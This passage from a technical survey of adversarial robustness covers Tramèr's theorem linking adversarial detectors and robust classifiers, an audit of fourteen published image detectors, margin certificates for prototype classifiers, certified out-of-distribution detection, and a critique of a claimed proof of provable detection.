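For example, suppose the inputs are points on a line, with one class at 0 and the other at 10. A distance detector accepts anything within 1 of either point and gives it that point's class. An attacker who starts at 0 has to reach 9 to get the wrong label accepted, so the detector is robust at ε = 8. If the attacker moves the input to 4, the detector rejects it. The search then covers 0 to 8, where the only accepted inputs lie between 0 and 1, so it returns the correct class. If the attacker moves the input to 6, the search covers 2 to 10 and returns the wrong class, but the guarantee only covers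 moves of up to 4.

Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a sender encodes one bit as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one codeword into the other takes three. The receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearest codeword. In the theorem, clean inputs correspond to codewords and the perturbation to the flipped bits.

A defender can also test a detector by running an approximate version of the proof's search, for instance by using gradient descent on the distance score, starting from a rejected input. If the search ends at an accepted, misclassified input within ε of the clean input, that input is an adversarial example that passes the detector.

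### From a classifier to a detector

The converse theorem converts a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2 into a detector. The detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label to every input within ε/2 of it. The detector's robust risk with rejection at distance ε is at most β.

The proof uses the midpoint m between a clean input x and an altered input x̂ within distance ε of x, so m is within ε/2 of both. If the classifier is robust at x, it labels m correctly. If the detector accepts x̂, then x̂ has the same correct label as m. The proof requires that a midpoint exists, which is always true when d comes from a norm.

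This construction lowers clean accuracy because the detector rejects clean images that lie within ε/2 of a decision boundary. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.13% accurate on clean images and 91.74% accurate under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 2/255. If no attack within that budget could lower the second figure, a detector built from this classifier would have a robust accuracy of at least 91.74% at 4/255, but its clean accuracy would also fall to 91.74%.

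Results for certified defences closely match the factor of two. Tramèr cites a certified classifier with 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and a certified detector with 37% at 8/255.

### Ninety per cent at 8/255

Tramèr compares two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. One is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The other can reject inputs and has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. In 2022 the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at 4/255, so experts would have immediately doubted the first result. By the two theorems, the second result is equivalent to the first apart from running time and clean accuracy, though it sounds more modest because many people think detection is easier than classification.

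Classifiers have improved since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the models in RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model there is 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.28% accurate at 8/255. The 75.28% figure is the one to compare with a detector tested at 16/255.

Figures at 4/255 are harder to find. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks for testing at a single budget, since robust accuracy falls at different rates for different models as the budget grows. When they moved away from the usual budget, nearly every defence changed rank, so the best model at 8/255 may not be the best at 4/255.

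Accuracy at 4/255 can still be estimated. Huang and colleagues' classifier reached 91.74% at 2/255 and 72.03% at 8/255, so its accuracy at 4/255 must lie in between. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced the method behind the 75.28% record, reports that a small network reached 84.59% on clean images, 77.72% at 2/255, 68.88% at 4/255 and 49.12% at 8/255. If the stronger models' accuracy curves have the same shape, both Huang and colleagues' classifier and the record holder reach between 85% and 86% at 4/255.

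A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would therefore still imply a classifier that beats the record, but by four or five percentage points instead of eleven, so such a result is less suspicious than it was in 2022.

Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling at larger budgets. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%. In a small test, people also labelled only about 90% of attacked images correctly, because the rest no longer looked like their original class. A detector with 95% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a classifier that exceeds both estimates.

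### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors from the literature. Few of the papers report robust risk with rejection, so he bounded it by adding up the possible errors:

R_rej(ε) ≤ false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean images.

The sum may count some images twice, so the papers' results could imply even higher robustness. A paper that reports only an AUROC gives no useful bound, which limited the choice of detectors.

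The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known at the time. These 12 include three distance-based detectors described earlier: Ma and colleagues' local intrinsic dimensionality detector, Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, and Feinman and colleagues' kernel density detector.

| Detector | Dataset and norm | ε | Robust accuracy with rejection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
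|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, L2 | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, but the margins vary. Feinman and colleagues' result is 7 points above the best classifier, while the result for one ImageNet detector is only 2 points above (7% against 5%). The two detectors that passed the check had robust accuracies of 66% and 30%, compared with 79% and 55% for the best classifiers.

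Some of the results still look too good. Lee and colleagues' figure implies a robust accuracy of 81% at 10/255, while the best model in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.28% at the easier budget of 8/255. Another CIFAR-10 detector in the audit implies 96% at 2/255, which is higher than even the *clean* accuracy of Huang and colleagues' classifier. Feinman and colleagues' lead, however, was small enough that newer classifiers may have overtaken it.

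The main reason for these figures is that most of the papers tested only fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Tramèr treats their detection rates as worst-case estimates, but some of the papers weren't meant to measure the worst case. Lee and colleagues' rates, for example, may be accurate for the attacks they ran.

Results from adaptive attacks can fail the check too. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) tested a detector on CIFAR-10 against adaptive L2 attacks of size 4. It missed at most 19% of them at a false positive rate of at most 20%, and the classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images. This gives a robust accuracy of at least 100 − 19 − 20 − 5 = 56%, while the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at size 2. On MNIST, the same study allowed changes of size 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker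 could often swap one digit for another within that limit, so a good detection rate there means the attack was weak.

### A fast detector without a fast classifier

The theorem doesn't rule out a fast and reliable detector, because the classifier built from that detector may be too slow to use. If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, each has up to nine options within 4 steps, including itself. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an exhaustive search of the images within that distance would cover as many as 10²⁹³¹ images.

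Error-correcting codes show that such a gap can exist. For a linear code, checking a message for errors takes one matrix multiplication, while finding the nearest codeword is NP-hard in general. Detection could be similarly easy for images.

Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use unlimited computing time to make a classifier more robust. The theorem gives an explicit recipe for building a robust classifier from a detector, using no more training data than the detector did. That is more informative than showing that a robust classifier exists, which would be no surprise, since human vision seems to be one. The data requirement matters because Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved for one synthetic problem that robustness requires more examples, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on attacked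 images can reach 100% robust accuracy on their training set, so the difficulty is in generalising to new images.

Later results weaken this argument somewhat. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, standard adversarial training reached 55.27% at 8/255. A slightly smaller network reached 67.31% with 20 million extra images from a diffusion model and no additional real photographs, so computation partly replaced data. But that computation took place during training, whereas Tramèr's classifier takes a finished detector and does its extra computation on each new input. Further gains also require increasing amounts of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people at 8/255 with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

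Running time also determines which other theorems carry over to detectors. Suppose that every classifier with a clean error of at most α, however slow, has a robust risk of at least β at distance ε. Then every detector with a clean error of at most α has a robust risk with rejection of at least β at distance 2ε, because a detector with a lower risk would yield a classifier that the assumption rules out. (Tramèr's paper has ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.) Proofs that a robust classifier is hard to compute don't carry over, because a fast detector would yield only a slow classifier.

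### Seeing the test inputs first

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) later used the connection to build a defence that combines rejection with transduction, in which the defender sees the unlabelled and possibly attacked test inputs before choosing a model. The defender looks for a classifier whose prediction stays constant within ε/3 of each relevant point, and rejects an input if the prediction changes within ε/3 of it.

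The proof is again a midpoint argument. Let z be the point a third of the way from the clean input to the attacked one. The attacked input is at most 2ε/3 from z, so their midpoint lies within ε/3 of both. If the classifier is correct and constant around z, and constant around the attacked input, it must give both points the same label.

In theory, if some classifier in the chosen family is robust to changes of size 2ε, the combination covers attacks of size 3ε, while the known guarantee for transduction alone covers attacks of size ε. However, the defender doesn't know the clean inputs and so can't locate z. The procedure therefore requires constant answers over a larger region, and it may find no suitable classifier.

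A practical version inspired by the proof reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of size 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier that Palumbo and colleagues cite. Ordinary classifiers have since reached 75.28% without rejecting anything or seeing the test inputs in advance.

### Attacks and inputs outside the theorem

The theorem is about the worst change an attacker can make within the budget, so a high detection rate against attackers who don't know about the detector implies nothing about classification. That rate may still be enough for a defender if attackers never learn about the detector.

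The theorem also places no limit on detecting natural OOD inputs. Its proof relies on the rejected input being within ε/2 of a clean input with a known label. A photograph of a house number has no such neighbour among pictures of animals and vehicles, and no correct label for the search to recover. A detector could therefore reject every house number without helping to build a robust classifier.

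The theorem doesn't cover some attacks, such as adversarial patches, because the usual measure of their size isn't a distance. A patch can change one connected area of a picture by any amount, and researchers usually measure its size by the area it covers. Two patches in opposite corners can each be small, but a single patch that made both changes would have to cover most of the picture. This violates the triangle inequality, which the proof relies on. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for patches.

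## Distance scores with provable guarantees

For some distance-based classifiers, a short proof shows that no attack up to a certain size can succeed. Computing that size for a given input takes little more than a subtraction.

### The margin certificate

A nearest-prototype classifier assigns an input x the class of its closest prototype. Let d₁ be the distance from x to that prototype, and d₂ the distance from x to the closest prototype of any other class. The margin is m = d₂ − d₁.

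By the triangle inequality, a perturbation δ changes each distance by at most ‖δ‖. After the attack, the predicted class still has a prototype within d₁ + ‖δ‖, and every prototype of another class is at least d₂ − ‖δ‖ away. The prediction therefore stays the same if

d₁ + ‖δ‖ < d₂ − ‖δ‖, which means ‖δ‖ < m/2.

If the classifier measures distances between features from a network φ with Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation δ moves the features by at most L‖δ‖. The same argument guarantees that the prediction stays the same when ‖δ‖ < m/(2L).

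An input with a margin of 1 is safe against every perturbation shorter than 0.5 if L = 1, but only against those shorter than 0.025 if L = 20. Multiplying all features by 10 doesn't improve the guarantee, because it multiplies both the margin m and L by 10. The ten-block residual network described earlier has a bound of about L = 58, so a margin of 1 would guarantee safety only against perturbations shorter than about 0.009. For comparison, the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74.

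The certificate can be pessimistic. With L2 distance and two prototypes w₁ and w₂, the decision boundary is the flat surface halfway between them, and its exact distance from x is

(d₂² − d₁²) / (2‖w₁ − w₂‖) = (m/2) · (d₁ + d₂)/‖w₁ − w₂‖.

The last factor is 1 if x lies on the line segment between the prototypes and larger everywhere else. For prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and an input at (1, 3), the margin is 1.08, so the certificate guarantees a distance of 0.54, but the boundary is 1 away. The certificate underestimates the distance most for images that are far from both prototypes compared with the distance between the two.

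### Rejection by margin

A small Lipschitz constant L makes certificates larger, but it also stops a distance score from flagging small attacks, as with raw pixel distance. This is because an attack within budget ε can raise the distance to the nearest prototype by at most Lε. A larger L lets the score react more strongly but also makes it easier for the attacker to change the label.

A detector can use the margin instead, and accept an input only if m > 2Lε. Suppose the classifier labels an original image x correctly, and the detector accepts an altered version x̂ within ε of x. The certificate for x̂ guarantees that every input within m(x̂)/(2L) of x̂ gets the same label as x̂. Since m(x̂) > 2Lε, this distance is greater than ε, so x is one of those inputs. The classifier therefore labels x̂ correctly too.

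However, the detector also rejects every clean input with a margin of 2Lε or less. An attacker can cause further rejections, because a perturbation of size ε can lower the margin by up to 2Lε. Only correctly classified inputs with a margin above 4Lε are guaranteed to be accepted with the right label under any such perturbation. Inputs that the classifier gets wrong even before an attack have no protection.

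A threshold of Lε is enough when the original image's margin is above Lε. The midpoint between the original and altered images then lies within the certified region of each, so all three points have the same label, as in Tramèr's proof.

### Certified prototype classifiers

Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, proved the m/2 certificate for any distance that comes from a norm, and tested how much it guarantees in practice. Their main model, generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ), places its prototypes directly among the pixels, so each prototype is itself an image and L is 1. Training minimises the average of

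(d₊ − d₋) / (d₊ + d₋),

where d₊ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d₋ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. This tends to widen the margin. A second model, GTLVQ, replaces single prototypes with flat surfaces, which can follow some of the variation within a class.

The table gives accuracies. The attacks were PGD for the L∞ budgets and Carlini-Wagner for the L2 budgets. The last column shows the best certified accuracy among the rival methods compared, most of which certify neural networks.

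| Model, dataset and budget | No attack | Under attack | Certified | Best rival, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, MNIST, L∞ 0.1 | 96.3% | 93.6% | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| GLVQ, MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 96.3% | 83.6% | 79.4% | 92.0% |
| GLVQ, CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | 40.7% | 34.5% | 34.5% | 53.9% |
| GLVQ, CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 40.7% | 20.5% | 20.4% | 32.0% |
| GTLVQ, MNIST, L2 1.58 | 97.1% | 74.1% | 44.7% | 69.0% |
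| GTLVQ, CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 59.5% | 51.0% | 44.0% | about 73% |

With L∞ distances, the certificate is nearly exact, since attacks succeed on almost every image it doesn't cover. With L2 distances, many MNIST images are neither certified nor successfully attacked, as one would expect if digits lie far from both prototypes. The main weakness is that raw-pixel prototypes classify photographs badly. On three tabular datasets with at most ten features, GLVQ's guarantees were about as good as those of robust decision trees, although Saralajew and colleagues reported the best of several training runs.

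GLVQ's advantage is speed. The best competing method for the L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a certificate from the votes. It needs about 100,000 passes through the network and 15 seconds per image. GLVQ certifies all 10,000 test images in the time smoothing takes to certify one.

The rivals' figures date from 2020, but provable accuracy is still far below accuracy measured with attacks. The certified classifier that Tramèr cites keeps 39% accuracy under perturbations of 4/255, while the best model in Bunzel's survey keeps 75.28% at 8/255. The second figure was measured with AutoAttack, and a better attack could lower it.

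The training loss matters as much as the use of prototypes. Saralajew and colleagues also trained prototypes with a softmax over squared L2 distances, a formula much like Snell and colleagues'. This model classified 98.3% of clean digits correctly, but only 6.0% under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.1. GLVQ with L2 distances classified about 82% correctly under the same attack.

A likely reason is that the softmax depends on the difference between *squared* distances, which is m(d₁ + d₂). If an image is about 10 away from both prototypes, a margin m of 0.25 gives a difference of 5 and a confidence of 99.3%. The softmax loss is then close to zero, though the certificate is only 0.125.

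A certificate in one norm can also be weak in another. An L2 certificate of r guarantees a radius of only r/√n in the L∞ norm, where n is the number of pixel values. For MNIST, √n is 28, so the L2 version of GLVQ has a certified accuracy of 2.9% at an L∞ budget of 0.1, even though PGD failed on about 82% of the digits.

Saralajew and colleagues also used the L∞ version of GLVQ to reject digits with small margins. A threshold that protects against changes of 0.1 per pixel value rejected about 6% of clean MNIST digits, and one that protects against changes of 0.3 rejected about 20%. At the lower threshold, only 3% of all digits were classified correctly but rejected (96.3% minus 93.3% in the table), so roughly half of the rejected digits were misclassified. At the higher threshold, 17% of all digits were classified correctly but rejected, so most rejections were of correct answers.

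With the midpoint argument, the lower threshold also protects 93.3% of digits against changes of 0.2. Without rejection, GLVQ's certified accuracy at 0.2 is 88.5%.

### Carrying the certificate to deep features

Deep features would make prototypes far more accurate on photographs, but the certificate then depends on the Lipschitz constant L of the feature map φ. In *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, Khalid and Paaßen (2026) prove the general form of the step from m/2 to m/(2L). If the classifier's answer is constant within a distance r of φ(x) in feature space, it is constant within r/L of x in the input space. They call the theorem "somewhat trivial", and the difficult part is obtaining a network with a small, known L.

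Their training method adds random noise to each training image x to get a neighbour y, and adds to the loss

max(0, D(φ(x), φ(y)) − L·d(x, y)),

where D and d are squared Euclidean distances and L is set to 1. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, they combined this penalty with GLVQ in feature space, using one prototype per class. Accuracy without an attack was about 98% on MNIST and 70% on the other two. The combination held up better than GLVQ alone, the penalty alone or an ordinary network, but on the photographs small changes still flipped the answer.

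All the attacks were FGSM, so the results are weak evidence of robustness. Khalid and Paaßen also report accuracy under attack rather than certified accuracy. The training does not establish that L is 1, because the penalty only discourages stretching in the random directions it samples and may miss the worst direction, which an attacker looks for.

For example, suppose a network stretches one direction of a CIFAR-10 image tenfold and discards all the others. Its true L is 10. The penalty applies only if more than a tenth of the noise vector's length lies in that direction, which happens about once in 30 million samples in 3,072 dimensions. Fifty passes through 50,000 training images give 2.5 million samples, so the penalty would probably never apply during training, and the real guarantee would be a tenth of the assumed one. A valid certificate needs an upper bound on L that holds in every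 direction, such as the product of the layers' largest stretching factors, but such bounds are often very loose.

### Guarantees for unfamiliar inputs

With OOD inputs, the smoothness of a distance score helps the defender. If an OOD input scores above τ + Lε, no perturbation within the budget can bring it below the threshold τ. Even raw pixel distance can give such a guarantee for noise. An image of uniform random noise is at least about 16 away from any CIFAR-10 picture in L2 distance, so a perturbation of length 1.74 leaves it at least 14.3 away, still above the threshold of 13.7 estimated earlier for a 5% false positive rate. A photographed house number may be too close to the training images for the guarantee to apply.

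Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, built a similar guarantee into deep classifiers. They add two density models, p_in for the training data and p_out for other inputs, each a mixture of Gaussians. With equal weights on the two, the probability of class y is

p(y | x) = (p_in(x)·q(y | x) + p_out(x)/K) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x)),

where q is the network's softmax output and K is the number of classes. Write r for the ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x). Since q is at most 1, the confidence is at most (r + 1/K)/(r + 1). With ten classes and r = 0.01, that is 10.9%, however confident the network is.

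The ratio r goes to zero far from the data, so the confidence falls to 1/K. Hein and colleagues had already proved this behaviour for radial basis functions. Because r depends only on distances to the Gaussians' centres, the triangle inequality also bounds it over a ball around an input. Like the pixel-distance guarantee, this one is strongest for noise and weak for images that resemble the training data.

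Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) tried to provide guarantees for such pictures in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. They use interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits for every activation in the network. If a unit has weights 2 and −1 and both its inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeating this for every layer gives limits on the logits, and therefore an upper limit on the confidence anywhere in an L∞ ball around the image. Training lowers this upper limit for a set of unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10 the ball has a radius of 0.01, about a third of the usual attack budget.

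The limits become looser with every layer, which makes large networks hard to train this way. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, by Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022), therefore certifies only a separate small network g, which estimates the probability that an input is familiar. The combined output is

p(y | x) = g(x)·q(y | x) + (1 − g(x))/K.

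If g is at most u throughout the ball, the confidence there is at most u + (1 − u)/K, which is 14.5% for u = 0.05 and ten classes. The formula scales all class probabilities equally and adds the same constant to each, so the predicted label doesn't change and the classifier q keeps its accuracy. Certified classification reduced accuracy substantially in Saralajew and colleagues' comparison, where the best competing method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 classified only 49.5% of unattacked images correctly.

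Part of the reason is that g has the easier task of separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs, which Tramèr's theorem does not tie to robust classification. The guarantee does not protect against ordinary adversarial examples, because an attacked picture of a cat still shows a known class and g should be high for it. The guarantee also requires g to be low for the original unfamiliar input, which one can check for a given image but not ensure for every future one.

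### A claimed proof that attacks must be detectable

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) claim in *Provable Adversarial Detection* that adversarial perturbations of known classes leave unavoidable geometric traces. Their detector compares an image's neighbours in a network's feature space with its neighbours in a second space made from the pixels.

To build the second space, they multiply each pixel value by 10ᵏ, drop the decimals, and round the result to the next prime below or above it. A secret bit for each pixel decides the direction. With k = 2, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. The idea is that this rounding absorbs small changes, whereas the network amplifies them.

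The detector compares the two neighbourhoods mainly by their Gromov-Wasserstein distance. This distance matches the points of the two sets so that the distances *within* each set agree as closely as possible, then averages the squared differences. If two points are 1 apart in one space and their counterparts are 3 apart in the other, the distances differ by 2 for half of all ordered pairs (counting each point paired with itself), so the squared Gromov-Wasserstein distance is 2. A trained classifier makes the final decision from six such measurements.

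Two bounds carry the proof. Take the K nearest neighbours of an attacked image in feature space and split them into an inner group and an outer group, with a share θ in the outer one. Let γ be the gap between the two groups' distances from the image, and D the largest distance between neighbours in the prime space. The squared Gromov-Wasserstein distance is then at least

2θ(1 − θ)(γ − D)²,

or zero if D is larger than γ. For a clean image it is at most

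4(1 − 1/K)(R + R′)²,

where R and R′ are the distances to the K-th neighbour in the feature space and the prime space. If the first bound exceeds the second, a threshold between them separates the attack from the clean image. The theorem also allows the opposite order, with clean images scoring higher, but that requires at least as large a gap.

Both bounds are sound, but they are too loose to guarantee anything for typical CIFAR-10 images. The local measurements use K = 8, so γ would have to exceed 2.6 times R + R′ even if D were zero. With k = 4, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so rounding moves a pixel value by less than 0.004. Distances in the prime space are therefore almost the same as ordinary pixel distances, which are about 9.9 even to the nearest training image. The gap γ would have to be above 26, but it is 3.567 in the example that Kaul and colleagues show.

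The bounds on how much an attack can widen a neighbourhood assume that the image keeps the same nearest neighbours. If this holds in feature space, the guarantee disappears. Any two of the neighbours are at most 2R apart, so γ is at most 2R and the lower bound for attacks is at most 2R². The upper bound for clean images is at least 2R², so the lower bound for attacks can never exceed it. The assumption also excludes the attacks that matter most, those that move an image among the training examples of another class.

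Under the formula that Kaul and colleagues derive for γ, the guaranteed gap shrinks as the perturbation budget ε grows, although they state that it grows. The formula subtracts the average movement of the features from the gap of the clean image. Their assumption about the network limits this movement only from above, so it can't show that an attack moves the features far.

Even the claim that rounding absorbs small changes fails in some cases. In the example with 0.38, a change of 0.001 can alter the result, although changes of up to 0.01 are supposed to have no effect. Lowering the value to 0.379 gives 37, which is already prime, so a pixel that the secret bit had rounded up to 0.41 drops to 0.37.

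The final theorem says that a threshold makes no errors if the gap is positive and the measurement is accurate enough. Applying it therefore still requires showing that the gap is positive. The theorem also covers only a threshold on one distance, whereas the detector uses a trained classifier.

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. On CIFAR-10, the detector distinguished clean from attacked images with 97.9% accuracy for AutoAttack and 97.0% for Carlini-Wagner, compared with 68.9% and 73.6% for a Mahalanobis detector. When Kaul and colleagues trained their detector only on FGSM and PGD, it still reached 97.5% on Carlini-Wagner. Comparing pixel neighbours with feature neighbours may well reveal ordinary attacks, much as disagreement between layers does in DkNN. The role of the primes is less clear. Other ways of rounding lowered the accuracy from 94% to about 62%. This is surprising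 if the rounding hardly changes any distances, unless the alternatives were much coarser.

Kaul and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, and detection fell to between 84% and 90% on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images. Their attacker knows the design but not the secret bits, and tries to change the label while keeping the image's features close to those of the original. These aims conflict, because changing the label requires moving the features. The attacks also don't minimise the six measurements the detector relies on. A stronger attack might copy the features of an ordinary picture of the wrong class, as Sabour and colleagues did, so that the neighbourhood in feature space looks normal.

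Keeping the bits secret probably adds little protection. With k = 4, any two choices of bits give versions of a CIFAR-10 image at most 0.2 apart in L2 distance, about a fiftieth of the image's distance to its nearest neighbour. An attacker could guess the bits at random and still measure nearly the same distances as the defender.
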